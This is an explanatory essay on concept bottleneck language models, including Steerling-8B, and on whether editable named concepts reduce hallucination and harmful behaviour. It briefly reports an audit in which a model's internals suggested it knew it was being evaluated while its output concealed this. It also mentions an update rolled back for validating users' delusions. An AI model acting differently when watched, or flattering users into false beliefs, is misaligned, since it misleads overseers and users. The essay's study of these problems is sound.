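# Concept-based interpretable language models and whether they reduce hallucination and misalignment

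## What concept-based language models are and why they might be safer

A language model is a program that writes text, such as answers, summaries and computer code, by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Concept-based language models are a small family with an extra layer whose variables stand for ideas that a person can name, such as "sports", "sarcasm" or "state elections". A person can see which of these variables were active when the model wrote a given phrase, and can turn some of them up or down. The designers hope that this will make false statements and harmful behaviour easier to trace to a cause and correct. Guide Labs, a Californian start-up that builds such models, argued when it announced its seed funding that nobody can reliably debug, align or trust a model that they do not understand. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether a layer of named concepts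 provides the right kind of understanding.

### From text to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then updates these lists using information from the surrounding tokens. The resulting list at each position is called a hidden state, and it summarises the token and its context. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of whether people can use a model's internals to correct its mistakes.

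To choose a token, the model compares the hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the token's logit, or score. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write this as

ℓ_y = h · W_y,

where h is the hidden state and W_y the stored list for token y. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, such that a token whose logit is one point above another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. (Some models, called masked diffusion models, fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always continuing from the end, but they use hidden states and logits in the same way.)

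Training adjusts all these numbers so that the tokens that occur in the training text get high probabilities, but it does not assign a meaning to any single entry of the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that hidden states hold rich information about the computation but, as raw numbers, are opaque to a human reader.

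### The concept bottleneck

Concept-based models use a remedy from image recognition. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revisited the old idea that a model should first predict a set of named concepts and then use only those concepts to reach its answer. One of their two tasks was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. A first function, g, maps the x-ray, x, to ten numbers for clinical signs that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second function, f, maps those numbers to a grade, so the whole model is f(g(x)). To build it, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary neural network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a penalty during training whenever a unit's value differed from the radiologist's label. After training, the model predicts the concepts without needing labels.

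A smaller example shows what this buys. Suppose that a model rates restaurant reviews from one to five stars by way of two concepts, "food" and "service", each scored −1 for bad, 0 for not mentioned and +1 for good, and that its second stage is

rating = 3 + 1.5 × food + 0.5 × service.

A review reads: "Fine, creative food. And what service, only fifty minutes for the bill!" The first stage misses the sarcasm and scores both food and service +1, so the model predicts five stars. A person sees the +1 for service in the concept layer and changes it to −1. The prediction drops to four stars without any retraining, and the food still contributes 1.5 stars. The person also learns that the error was in detecting the quality of the service, not in weighing it against the food. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, lists this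 kind of debugging among the design's main advantages, along with readable explanations and the ability to intervene.

The weights here are invented, but the size of the drop is realistic. *CEBaB* (2022) is a collection of OpenTable reviews that crowd workers rated and labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise. Other workers then rewrote reviews to change one of the four. *MCCE* (2024), which uses the same data, reports that these edits expanded 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. When one worker changed the service at a jazz brunch from great to horrid and left the praise for the food alone, the majority rating fell from five stars to four.

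The *CEBaB* editor changed the review, though, while the person in the example changed a variable inside the model. Koh and colleagues stress that their interventions are of the second kind. Such interventions show what the model would predict if its value for a concept were different, which may not be what would happen if the world were different.

When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts with their true values, the typical error in the x-ray grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset, not from radiologists, so this only simulated human help. The benefit also depended on how they trained the model. When they trained both stages together but gave the concept labels very little weight relative to the final grade, using the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. The units were still named after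 clinical signs, but their values no longer matched those signs well.

Another difficulty is that the concepts can leave out relevant information. If a restaurant reviewer complains only about the price, for example, neither "food" nor "service" covers the complaint. According to Knab and colleagues, the concepts must carry everything in the input that bears on the answer. A designer can get around this by letting some information pass directly from input to answer, through what Koh and colleagues call a side channel. But then nobody can cleanly edit a single concept, because the side channel may carry it too.

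A few hundred concepts may be enough for text classification, and the first bottleneck models for language that *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists were classifiers. Generating text is much more demanding because almost anything can matter to the next token. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text generation by adding a concept layer to existing models. Guide Labs trained its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with a concept layer from the start. Both approaches produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary instead of a star rating, but the arithmetic has the same form. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes how the Guide Labs design multiplies each concept's strength by a fixed number for that concept and token, then adds the result to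 the token's logit, just as the service score was multiplied by 0.5 and added to the rating.

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a natural-language description of what the variable represents. The description is a claim about the variable, so it can be wrong.

### Built-in and post-hoc interpretability

A concept bottleneck is a form of built-in interpretability, in which designers impose readable structure on a model during training. Most research is instead on post-hoc interpretability, which analyses a finished model that was not designed to be readable. The simplest post-hoc tool is the probe, a small formula that researchers fit to detect a concept in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each hidden state with a few active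 features from a large dictionary.

Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained a standard network to grade the x-rays without any concepts and then fitted probes to it. The best probe had an average error of 0.68 on the clinical signs, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model. When the task was identifying bird species, probes got about 9% of the birds' attributes wrong and the bottleneck model about 3%. They add that even an accurate probe does not show how to change that one concept inside the model. Madsen and colleagues also object that a probe can detect information in a hidden state that the model does not use. The features found by sparse autoencoders can be hard to label correctly, too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers had taken to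 mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

In the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026), Adebayo compares all post-hoc work to reading tea leaves. He is the chief executive of Guide Labs, which sells the alternative. The comparison also seems too harsh, because post-hoc methods work on the models that people already use, and concept bottlenecks so far do not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a pair of networks to translate hidden states into plain text and back again. Using these translations in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the internal state suggested that the model was aware of being evaluated, though its written output never mentioned this. They checked those findings with independent methods. The case for building concepts in therefore has to rest on built-in concepts being more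 dependable for reading a model and, above all, for changing what it does.

### Hallucination and misalignment

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false, or that the source given to the model does not support. Adebayo gives the well-known example of lawyers who submitted briefs citing judicial decisions that an AI assistant had fabricated. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend, ranging from harmful answers to deliberate deception. Adebayo's example is a major model update that the developer had to roll back after the model began to validate delusions.

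The two overlap, since a model that agrees with a delusion is also saying something false, but they probably call for different remedies. A variable in the model that represents whether a court case exists would help with the invented ruling. It would not help with the flattering update, where the problem is a tendency to agree.

The designers accordingly promise more about harmful behaviour than about factual errors. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person finds the concepts that were active during a harmful output and suppresses them, without further training. On factual errors, the same post says only that learning that a claim traces to a poor or outdated source is "the first step toward correcting it". *Dieses KI-Sprachmodell zeigt genau, wo seine Antworten herkommen* (2026), in the German technology magazine t3n, went further and said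 that the new transparency should lead to fewer hallucinations. That conclusion needs more support than the fact that errors are easier to trace.

### The argument for safety

The argument below combines separate claims by Guide Labs and by Sun and colleagues, who do not present it in this form. Its intended conclusion is that people can get a concept-based language model to make fewer false statements and behave less harmfully than an ordinary one by reading and editing its concepts.

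1. The model's predictions depend on the named concepts.
2. Each name describes what its variable carries.
3. The concepts include ones that separate true from false statements, or harmful from harmless behaviour.
4. Editing a concept changes the behaviour as intended and little else.
5. The model stays able enough to be worth using.

The designers themselves consider it essential that predictions depend on the concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that released the model, explains that edits matter only if predictions really flow through the concepts. If the restaurant model had a direct path from the review to the rating, for example, a person could set service to −1 and the stars would hardly move. It also matters whether the concepts are named. Steerling-8B has about 33,000 concepts that its designers named in advance, about 100,000 that it learned without labels, and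 a remainder that belongs to neither group. A prediction can therefore run through the concept layer and still depend little on the concepts that people named.

Each variable's name must also describe what the variable contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, a fault called leakage. The numbers still predict exactly what will happen when someone edits the variable, but that person does not know they are also editing information about gender. Names may be wrong even in simple models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined models of the kind Koh and colleagues had proposed and found that the concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

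Accurately named concepts help only if they cover what a reader wants to detect. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the Guide Labs team member who announced Steerling-8B listed "toxicity" and "alignment" among its supervised concepts, so there are at least some concepts to check for harmful behaviour. False statements are harder to detect. A commenter in the same discussion wondered what the model would show for an invented citation and guessed that it would still point to scientific sources. The worry is reasonable, because concepts like "case law" and "legal citation" would be active for both a real ruling and a fabricated one. Unless the activation of some other concept differs between the two, a person can read the whole layer correctly and still miss the fabrication.

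The case for editing assumes that changing a concept has the intended effect and leaves other behavior alone, and the second assumption gets less attention. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) demonstrates a chat product that runs on Steerling-8B. When asked to describe a computer scientist, it gave a very male description. After Plant and Guo suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", it gave a gender-neutral one, as intended. But a concept with that name presumably covers nurses and plumbers too, and a single before-and-after pair cannot show what else the model had stopped writing.

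Work on ordinary language models also gives grounds for doubt. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single list of numbers to add to a model's internal state, and it steered the model towards four different tasks depending only on how strongly he applied it. He concludes that we should expect a network to respond to any intervention in complex ways. A concept bottleneck avoids part of this problem, because the path from concepts to logits is simple arithmetic and the effect on the next token is known exactly. But the new token becomes part of the text, every later hidden state depends on it, and the layers that compute those hidden states are as complicated as in any other model. *Interpretability without actionability*, which tested Steerling-8B alongside Qwen, reports in its subtitle that near-perfect internal representations did not allow mechanistic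 methods to correct the models' errors. If this result holds up, being able to interpret a model's internal state does not guarantee being able to correct its errors.

Knab and colleagues write that a small set of readable concepts loses information, and that a larger set or a more complicated second stage recovers it but makes the model harder to read. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck model did slightly better than the standard model on x-rays but modestly worse on birds, where it misidentified 19.9% of the photographs against the standard model's 17.5%. Ismail and colleagues say that for language models the loss of ability is a small "fixed tax" that does not grow with the model. Ability matters for safety because people will not give up a strong model for a weak one that is easier to read. A weaker model is also likely to get more facts wrong, which could offset the corrections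 its concepts help people make.

The conclusion needs all five premises because each rules out a failure that the other four allow. A model whose predictions depend entirely on concepts is no safer if none of those concepts tracks truth or harm, and a perfect concept for deception is of little use if editing it also ruins the rest of the answer. Someone who only wants a warning when a model starts to write something dangerous doesn't need the premise about editing. They don't need the premise that predictions depend on the concepts either, since a variable may be a good warning sign even if it doesn't affect the predictions. But an ordinary probe could also give that warning, without a specially built model.

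## Adding a concept layer to an existing language model

Converting an ordinary language model into a concept-based one takes the least computation. Sun and colleagues attach a concept layer near the output of a finished model and train the whole model a little further, which took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning (extra training on a particular task). They built one version that classifies text and another that writes it. The classifier is about as accurate as an ordinary model, but this is weak evidence that its concepts are right. The version that writes text allows a more direct test of whether predictions depend on the concepts.

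### Building the classifier

The method starts by asking ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. For Yelp reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, this produced 248 concepts, including "Overpriced" and "Amazing flavors". For DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, it produced 476.

Every training text then needs a score for every concept. If a language model had to judge each pair, DBpedia alone would take 560,000 × 476 queries, or about 267 million. Sun and colleagues instead use a sentence-embedding model, a small network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of concept c for text x is

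S_c(x) = E(c) · E(x),

where E(c) and E(x) are the two lists. Scoring all of DBpedia this way took less than two hours.

Similarity is only a rough guide to whether a concept applies. For example, a review that says "not at all overpriced" probably gets a high score for "Overpriced". The third step therefore corrects the scores using the training text's true class. It keeps a score only if it is positive and its concept belongs to that class, and sets all other scores to zero. If a Yelp review is labeled "negative", "Amazing flavors" gets a zero even if the reviewer praised the food.

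Koh and colleagues made their concept layer by resizing a layer of their image network. According to *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), which describes an earlier text classifier, this would damage a language model, because the model represents a text with far more numbers than there are concepts. Sun and colleagues take the safer approach of adding a separate layer on top. They train the language model and the new layer together until the layer's values resemble the corrected scores.

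Finally, they set negative concept values to zero, since a negative amount of "Overpriced" could mean either good value or no mention of the price. They then fit a linear layer that scores each class as a weighted sum of the concept values, like the star rating in the restaurant example. A penalty pushes many of the weights to zero, so a person can read the fairly short list of concepts that count for or against each class.

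Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. The resulting classifier got 94.1% of film-review sentences right (compared with 94.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa-base), 98.1% of Yelp reviews (97.8%), 94.5% of AG News articles (95.1%) and 99.3% of DBpedia entries (99.2%). The concept layer therefore lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on these tasks. Without the correction step, accuracy was one to five points lower on each dataset.

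### How well the names fit

The correction step makes each concept's target value depend on the right answer, so the layer can match its targets well only by working out the class first. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from a form of leakage, in which variables labeled as concepts actually encode the class.

Graded scores make leakage easier. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a concept for whether a bird has a gray breast. A person would score a blue breast 0, but a model that can output any value may output 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray. The second stage can then use that information, even though it has nothing to do with whether the breast is gray. Sun and colleagues' classifier also uses graded scores.

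The texts that activate a concept most strongly show what its variable responds to. In one of Sun and colleagues' top five film-review sentences for "Great chemistry between actors", the reviewer only calls Salma Hayek stunning as Frida. In the top sentence for "Clever and unexpected humor", the reviewer complains about a film that treats knees in the crotch as inherently funny. These variables seem closer to "praise for acting" and "anything about comedy". Crowd workers rated how well the concept names fitted their top texts, averaging 3.5 out of 5 for the film reviews and between 4.1 and 4.6 for the other three datasets. A rival method averaged 2.75, but Sun and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 texts per dataset because its labels were slow to produce.

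*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on five datasets and two base models, with less favorable results. It measured concept detection by F1, which is high only if the layer finds most of the texts to which a concept applies and raises few false alarms. The scores ranged from 25% to 69%. In one case, the classifier put 99.4% of DBpedia entries in the right class with a concept F1 of only 42%. These figures may understate how well the method detects concepts, because Bhan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, took their concept labels from another language model and had to convert the graded scores to yes or no. Still, a gap of this size suggests that a classifier can reach the right answer through concepts it detects poorly, so accuracy on the task is weak evidence that the concepts are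 named correctly.

The evidence is better for the concept "Overpriced". When Sun and colleagues deleted it from the Yelp classifier, 2,726 test reviews switched from negative to positive. A separate model judged that 79% of these reviews did say that something was overpriced and found no clear complaint of that kind in the rest, so the name mostly fits.

### Searching for concepts

A single request to ChatGPT may miss concepts that matter. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) starts with no concepts and uses the model's errors to find them. For example, the list might so far contain "food quality" and "atmosphere". Two reviews praise both, but one gives three stars because the menu is limited and the other gives five and praises the choice. The model cannot distinguish them from these concepts alone. Given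 examples like these, GPT-4 generates the concept "menu variety", which stays on the list if it improves predictions on a sample of the training texts. After up to 30 rounds, GPT-4 scores each new text on every concept, usually as −1, 0 or +1, and a linear layer adds up the scores.

With about 250 training texts per task, this method averaged 89.6% on three sentiment tasks, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On fake news detection, it scored 75.5%, against 95.0%. To find out why, Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's concept scores with those of crowd workers. The median correlation was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news. For the concept "Fact Checking", for example, GPT-4 would label a text as fact-checkable although it had no outside sources to consult. Ludan and colleagues also suspect that a linear layer is too simple for this task, because whether a claim is true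 can depend on when someone made it.

The "Fact Checking" concept matters for hallucination. It is clearly named and relevant to the task, but the text alone often doesn't contain the information needed to give it the right value. A concept layer can make information readable only if the model has that information.

Feng and colleagues treat the choice of concepts as a problem in statistics. They keep a small set, often about five, and repeatedly try to replace one of them. A language model sees a summary of the phrases that best predict the outcome in one part of the data, for example half, and proposes replacements. The rest of the data decides. In the simplest version, the search accepts a new set c′ in place of the old set c with probability

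α = min{1, p(y₂ | y₁, c′) / p(y₂ | y₁, c)},

where y₁ stands for the outcomes in the first part and y₂ for those in the second. If the new set makes the second part's outcomes more likely, the search always accepts it. If it makes them half as likely, the search accepts it half the time. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions and with enough data, this settles on the best set of concepts even if the language model's suggestions are poor.

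One test of the method took place at a hospital that wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Adding four concepts from doctors' notes to an existing model raised its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.60 to 0.64. With only 500 test patients, the uncertainty range for the new AUC was 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain may be partly due to chance. Four clinicians gave the concepts an average relevance rating of 2.5 out of 3, compared with 2.1 or less for concepts from other methods. The clinicians also said some concepts suggested things the hospital could do, such as making sure follow-up appointments were scheduled.

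Both methods find good concepts for a well-defined question, but neither generates text. The same is true of many newer methods. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) predicts a text's class only from its similarity to each concept, so a few examples are enough. *Gated Concept Adapters* reports concepts at several layers of the model instead of only the last, but it is also about understanding text rather than generating it.

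### Why open-ended text is harder

A classifier's concepts only need to contain enough information to choose between a few possible answers. For example, a classifier can label an article as sport without information about who won the match. A language model writing that article needs more information, including the winner, the score, the rules of grammar and the last few words it wrote.

Suppose a model computes its logits only from the activations of four concepts, "world", "sport", "business" and "technology". Two unfinished sentences, one ending in "the prime minister of" and the other in "the prime minister has", are both world news, so their activations could easily be the same. The model would then have to give "France" the same probability after both. To avoid this, its designers would need many more concepts, including ones for grammar and names, and would need to know their values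 at each position in a text instead of once per text.

Researchers can also check whether a classifier's list of concepts is long enough. Bhan and colleagues train their classifier with and without a direct path from the language model to the answer. They add concepts until the version without the path does at least 95% as well as the version with it, then remove the path permanently. They needed only 12 to 19 concepts for each dataset. Sun and colleagues kept a second path because they concluded that no concept layer could hold everything a model needs in order to write.

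### The second path

For writing, they converted Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The concept layer turns each hidden state into concept activations, a_j. Beside it, a second layer turns the same hidden state into numbers that have no names, s_m. Sun and colleagues call this the unsupervised layer. A linear layer reads both, so the logit of token y is

ℓ_y = Σ_j a_j × W_jy + Σ_m s_m × V_my,

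plus a constant, where W_jy and V_my are the layer's weights for that token. The first sum comes from the concepts and the second from everything else.

The concepts in this experiment were just the datasets' class labels, which made it easy to check whether the layer detected them. That means two concepts for film reviews, two for Yelp, four for AG News and 14 for DBpedia, far fewer than the hundreds in the classifier. (Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four concepts for harmful and harmless queries and answers.)

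Training penalises the model for wrong concept activations, poor next-token predictions and large weights from concepts to tokens. None of these penalties makes the model use its concepts. The unsupervised layer receives the same hidden state, so it can encode the topic just as well. If anything, it has an advantage, because only the weights from the concept layer are penalised for being large.

Sun and colleagues therefore add adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn towards opposite goals. A linear classifier looks only at the unsupervised layer and learns to predict the concept label. Meanwhile, the unsupervised layer learns to make the classifier's guesses as uncertain as possible, by minimising

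Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. For the four news topics, this sum is 0 if the classifier is certain and about −1.39 if it gives each topic 25%. If the unsupervised layer stops carrying the topic, the classifier can do no better than guess. After training, Sun and colleagues throw the classifier away.

To test control over the output, they start from an empty prompt, set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and let the model write 100 tokens. Another classifier checks whether the text belongs to the chosen class, and steerability is the share of texts that do. The table compares models trained with and without the adversarial step.

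| | Film reviews | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Success if texts fell evenly into the classes at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Steerability, no adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Steerability, adversarial training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Concept accuracy, no adversarial training | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Concept accuracy, adversarial training | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
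| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Perplexity, adversarial training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

Sun and colleagues describe steerability without adversarial training as close to random. That seems fair for the film reviews but too strong for AG News and DBpedia, where steerability was two to three times the chance rate. Even so, steering the DBpedia model failed 79% of the time without adversarial training and 24% of the time with it.

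Adversarial training hardly changes concept accuracy. With or without it, the "sport" variable is high when the text is about sport. But raising the variable reliably makes the model write about sport only if the model had adversarial training. Testing only whether the concepts matched the text would have missed that the model trained without it largely ignored its concepts when choosing words.

A path around the concept layer is a serious problem for the premise that predictions depend on the named concepts. The model will learn to use such a path, because training penalizes poor predictions equally whichever path the information takes. Designers who add a concept layer therefore also have to block the other path or remove the concept information from it, and then test whether that worked.

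Removing concept information from the unsupervised layer worked fairly well here, but a linear classifier may overlook information that the layer stores in a more complicated form. This may matter less than it seems, since the output layer is also linear. The adversarial step also removes only what the labels describe, so everything the model needs to write, apart from sentiment or topic, can still pass through unnamed numbers. Setting a concept to 100 shows that a large change to it affects the text, but doesn't measure how much the concepts contribute during normal generation.

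The perplexity figures measure how fluent the text is, not whether it is true. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a value of 13 means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. Sun and colleagues calculated it with the original Llama 3 8B. They consider the concept model's scores similar to those of ordinary fine-tuning, because perplexity can quickly rise to around 500 when a sentence isn't fluent. On Yelp, though, the concept model's perplexity is about twice that of ordinary fine-tuning.

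### A language model for proteins

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, ran into the same problem with a much smaller vocabulary. Their model, which they trained from scratch, fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. It has 33 possible tokens and 718 concepts, ranging from the organism that a protein comes from to how strongly it repels water. It multiplies its estimate of each concept, ĉ_i, by a learned list of numbers, e_i, to get

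z_i = ĉ_i × e_i,

and a linear layer predicts the missing amino acid from all the z_i together with an "unknown" part that has no labels. In place of an adversary, a penalty discourages the known and unknown parts from pointing in the same direction. Ismail and colleagues say that this encourages the two to hold different information but does not guarantee it.

They consider the unknown part unavoidable because a fixed list of concepts can't hold everything a generative model needs, and leaving the rest out would reduce performance too much. If 718 concepts are too few for a language with 33 tokens, a list of that size seems unlikely to be enough for English.

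Control over the output was nonetheless very good. In one test, Ismail and colleagues blanked out 5% of a protein and had the model raise or lower one of 14 physical properties. The property changed in the intended direction almost every time, over 15% more often than in models that received the same concepts as tags in the input. Those models could generate output without using the tags, much as Sun and colleagues' model could bypass its concepts. When Ismail and colleagues changed two properties at once, both changed in the intended direction 94% of the time, against 25% by chance.

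They also showed that a person can predict from the weights when control will fail. In a sound model, acidic amino acids had negative weights for electric charge and basic ones had positive weights, as expected from chemistry. They then trained a model with one concept, aromaticity, deliberately scaled badly. Its weights for aromaticity were almost zero, which suggested that editing the concept would do nothing, and the edit did fail to control the output.

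This is probably close to the best case for a concept-based language model. Standard software computes the physical properties directly from the amino acids, so the labels for those properties are reliable and it's easy to measure whether an edit worked. There is no such formula for sarcasm or toxicity, let alone for whether a sentence is true.

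## A language model trained with concepts from the start

Guide Labs had to produce its own concept labels before it could train Steerling-8B, because no standard software can label ordinary text with concepts. It released the model's weights in February 2026. In a technical report on the model, Madsen and colleagues argue that concepts are best built in while a model is still forming its internal representations, because later fine-tuning can only restructure what is already there. How well the concepts match their names depends on the labels and the training.

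### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that suited a general language model. One had 40,000 entries, all of them common single words, and others, such as Sun and colleagues' list of four news topics, were far too short. So the company built Atlas, a system that derives concepts from the training text.

Atlas starts with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code. It splits them into 44 million chunks of whole sentences, usually around 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, then tags each chunk with short phrases for its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For example, one chunk explains how a player's chances of finding a rare "shiny" Pokémon rise with the length of a streak. Its tags include "video-games" and "shiny-mechanics"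 for the topic, "how-to" for the purpose and "neutral" for the tone.

Guide Labs chose Mistral mainly because it reliably kept to the required format. Badly formatted answers for 1% of the chunks would have spoiled nearly half a million of them. One family of smaller models got stuck in loops, and another often filled in the wrong number of fields.

The tagging produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Many of these mean almost the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Atlas therefore turns each tag into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rates how well the tags in each cluster belong together, and Atlas discards about 17,000 low-scoring clusters. Mistral then gives each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Atlas then merges near-duplicates in up to three rounds, which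 leaves about 33,600 concepts.

Guide Labs then added fixed lists of about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for alignment, bringing the total to 33,732. Science accounts for 38% of the labels, technology and the social sciences for 15% each and medicine for 8%. These proportions reflect the topics of the training text, and nobody chose them with safety in mind. The eight alignment labels are the obvious ones to check for harmful behaviour, although some of the ordinary topic labels may also help. Mistral, like GPT-4 with the "Fact Checking" concept, had no outside sources, so its labels are unlikely to separate true statements from false ones.

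The full training corpus has about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as Mistral tagged. To label them all, Madsen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. They chose these chunks so that rare concepts came up more often. Like Sun and colleagues' scoring method, the annotator compares lists of numbers that represent chunks and concepts, but it also learns from examples which chunks a concept applies to.

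Those examples show which concepts a chunk has, but not which it lacks. A chunk that Mistral didn't tag with anything about contract law may still be about it. This makes it hard to measure the annotator's accuracy in the usual way, since some of its apparent false alarms are correct.

Madsen and colleagues instead had a language model rate how well labels fitted their chunks, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). Mistral's original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50 and the annotator's labels for new chunks 2.94. A 3 means the concept is "moderately present", so the labels Steerling-8B learned from are often only loosely related to the text. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success because they would rather include a marginal concept than miss a relevant one. That makes sense for building a broad list, but it is lenient for naming variables that people are supposed to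 rely on.

Mistral, the model that had written the tags and the names, was also the judge. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small samples, which is some evidence that the scores weren't inflated by Mistral judging its own work.

A separate test with people checked the names. For each of 100 concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that are unusually common in its chunks, using the ratio

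lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

where P(w | c) is how often word w occurs in chunks labelled with concept c and P(w) is how often it occurs overall. If "plaintiff" is one word in 1,000 in a concept's chunks but one in 100,000 elsewhere, for example, its lift is about 100. Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name the concept behind each one. They found a clearly recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% as incoherent.

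Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of different concepts with similar labels averaged 2.72. This is fairly good evidence that Mistral names a group of texts about as well as a person does. But 34 concepts are only about 0.1% of the list, and the test covered only the labelled text, so a variable in Steerling-8B could still represent something other than what its name describes, even if the name fits the text well.

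### Writing by filling in blanks

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. During training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens with a special mask token, which works like a blank in a fill-in-the-gaps exercise. The model has to predict the original tokens from the ones that remain. The training loss is

L = −(1/|M|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x′),

where M is the set of blanks, x′ is the text with the blanks in it and xᵢ is the original token at blank i. Take the sentence "The jury reached its verdict after two days", with "verdict" and "days" blanked out. If the model gives "verdict" a probability of 50% and "days" 25%, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. Since the share of blanks varies, the model practises everything from restoring a single word to writing almost from scratch.

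To write new text, Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks. It predicts a token for every blank, fills in the one it is most confident about and repeats this until the block is full. Then it moves on to the next 64 blanks. It can therefore settle on the end of a sentence before the beginning. (The version trained to follow instructions took this too far. It sometimes started at the end of a block and worked backwards, filling the whole block with end-of-text tokens, until its developers prohibited that token during generation.)

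Each position in a block can use information from the rest of that block and from earlier blocks, but not from later ones. In a standard masked diffusion model, every position can depend on every other position in the text, so the model has to redo all its calculations whenever it fills in a blank. Steerling-8B avoids much of this computation because it can store the results for finished blocks, which later blocks don't affect.

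Guide Labs preferred this design to a model that writes one token after another for two reasons. First, ideas usually span several tokens, so it is useful to work on a whole phrase at once. Second, the design makes it easier to find out which words in a prompt matter. Researchers can test this by removing a word and seeing how the output changes, but something has to take the word's place. Ordinary language models have no input that means "there is a word here, but we don't know which", so researchers often use zeros or padding tokens. The model never learned to treat these as missing words, so a change in the output may come from the strange input rather than the loss of the word.

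In Steerling-8B, the mask token marks a word as unknown, because the model has learned from a huge number of examples what to predict when a word is missing. To preserve this meaning, Madsen and colleagues masked the users' messages as well as the answers when they trained the model to follow instructions. LLaDA, a similar model, was trained with only the answers masked.

The concept layer doesn't need any of this. Ismail and colleagues also added it to ordinary language models that generate text from left to right, and people could still read and edit the concepts.

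### Splitting the hidden state

For each position in the text, the layers described so far produce a hidden state, h, of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would turn h directly into logits, but Steerling-8B first splits it into parts.

One small network estimates the activation of each of the 33,732 known concepts, the ones with labels from Atlas. Another does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. Every activation lies between 0 and 1 and represents the probability that the concept is present. Each concept also has its own list of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. The model multiplies each embedding by the concept's activation and adds up the results:

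k̂ = Σ kᵢ × Kᵢ and û = Σ uⱼ × Uⱼ,

where kᵢ and Kᵢ are the activation and embedding of known concept i, and uⱼ and Uⱼ are those of unknown concept j. The residual is whatever remains of the hidden state:

ε = h − k̂ − û.

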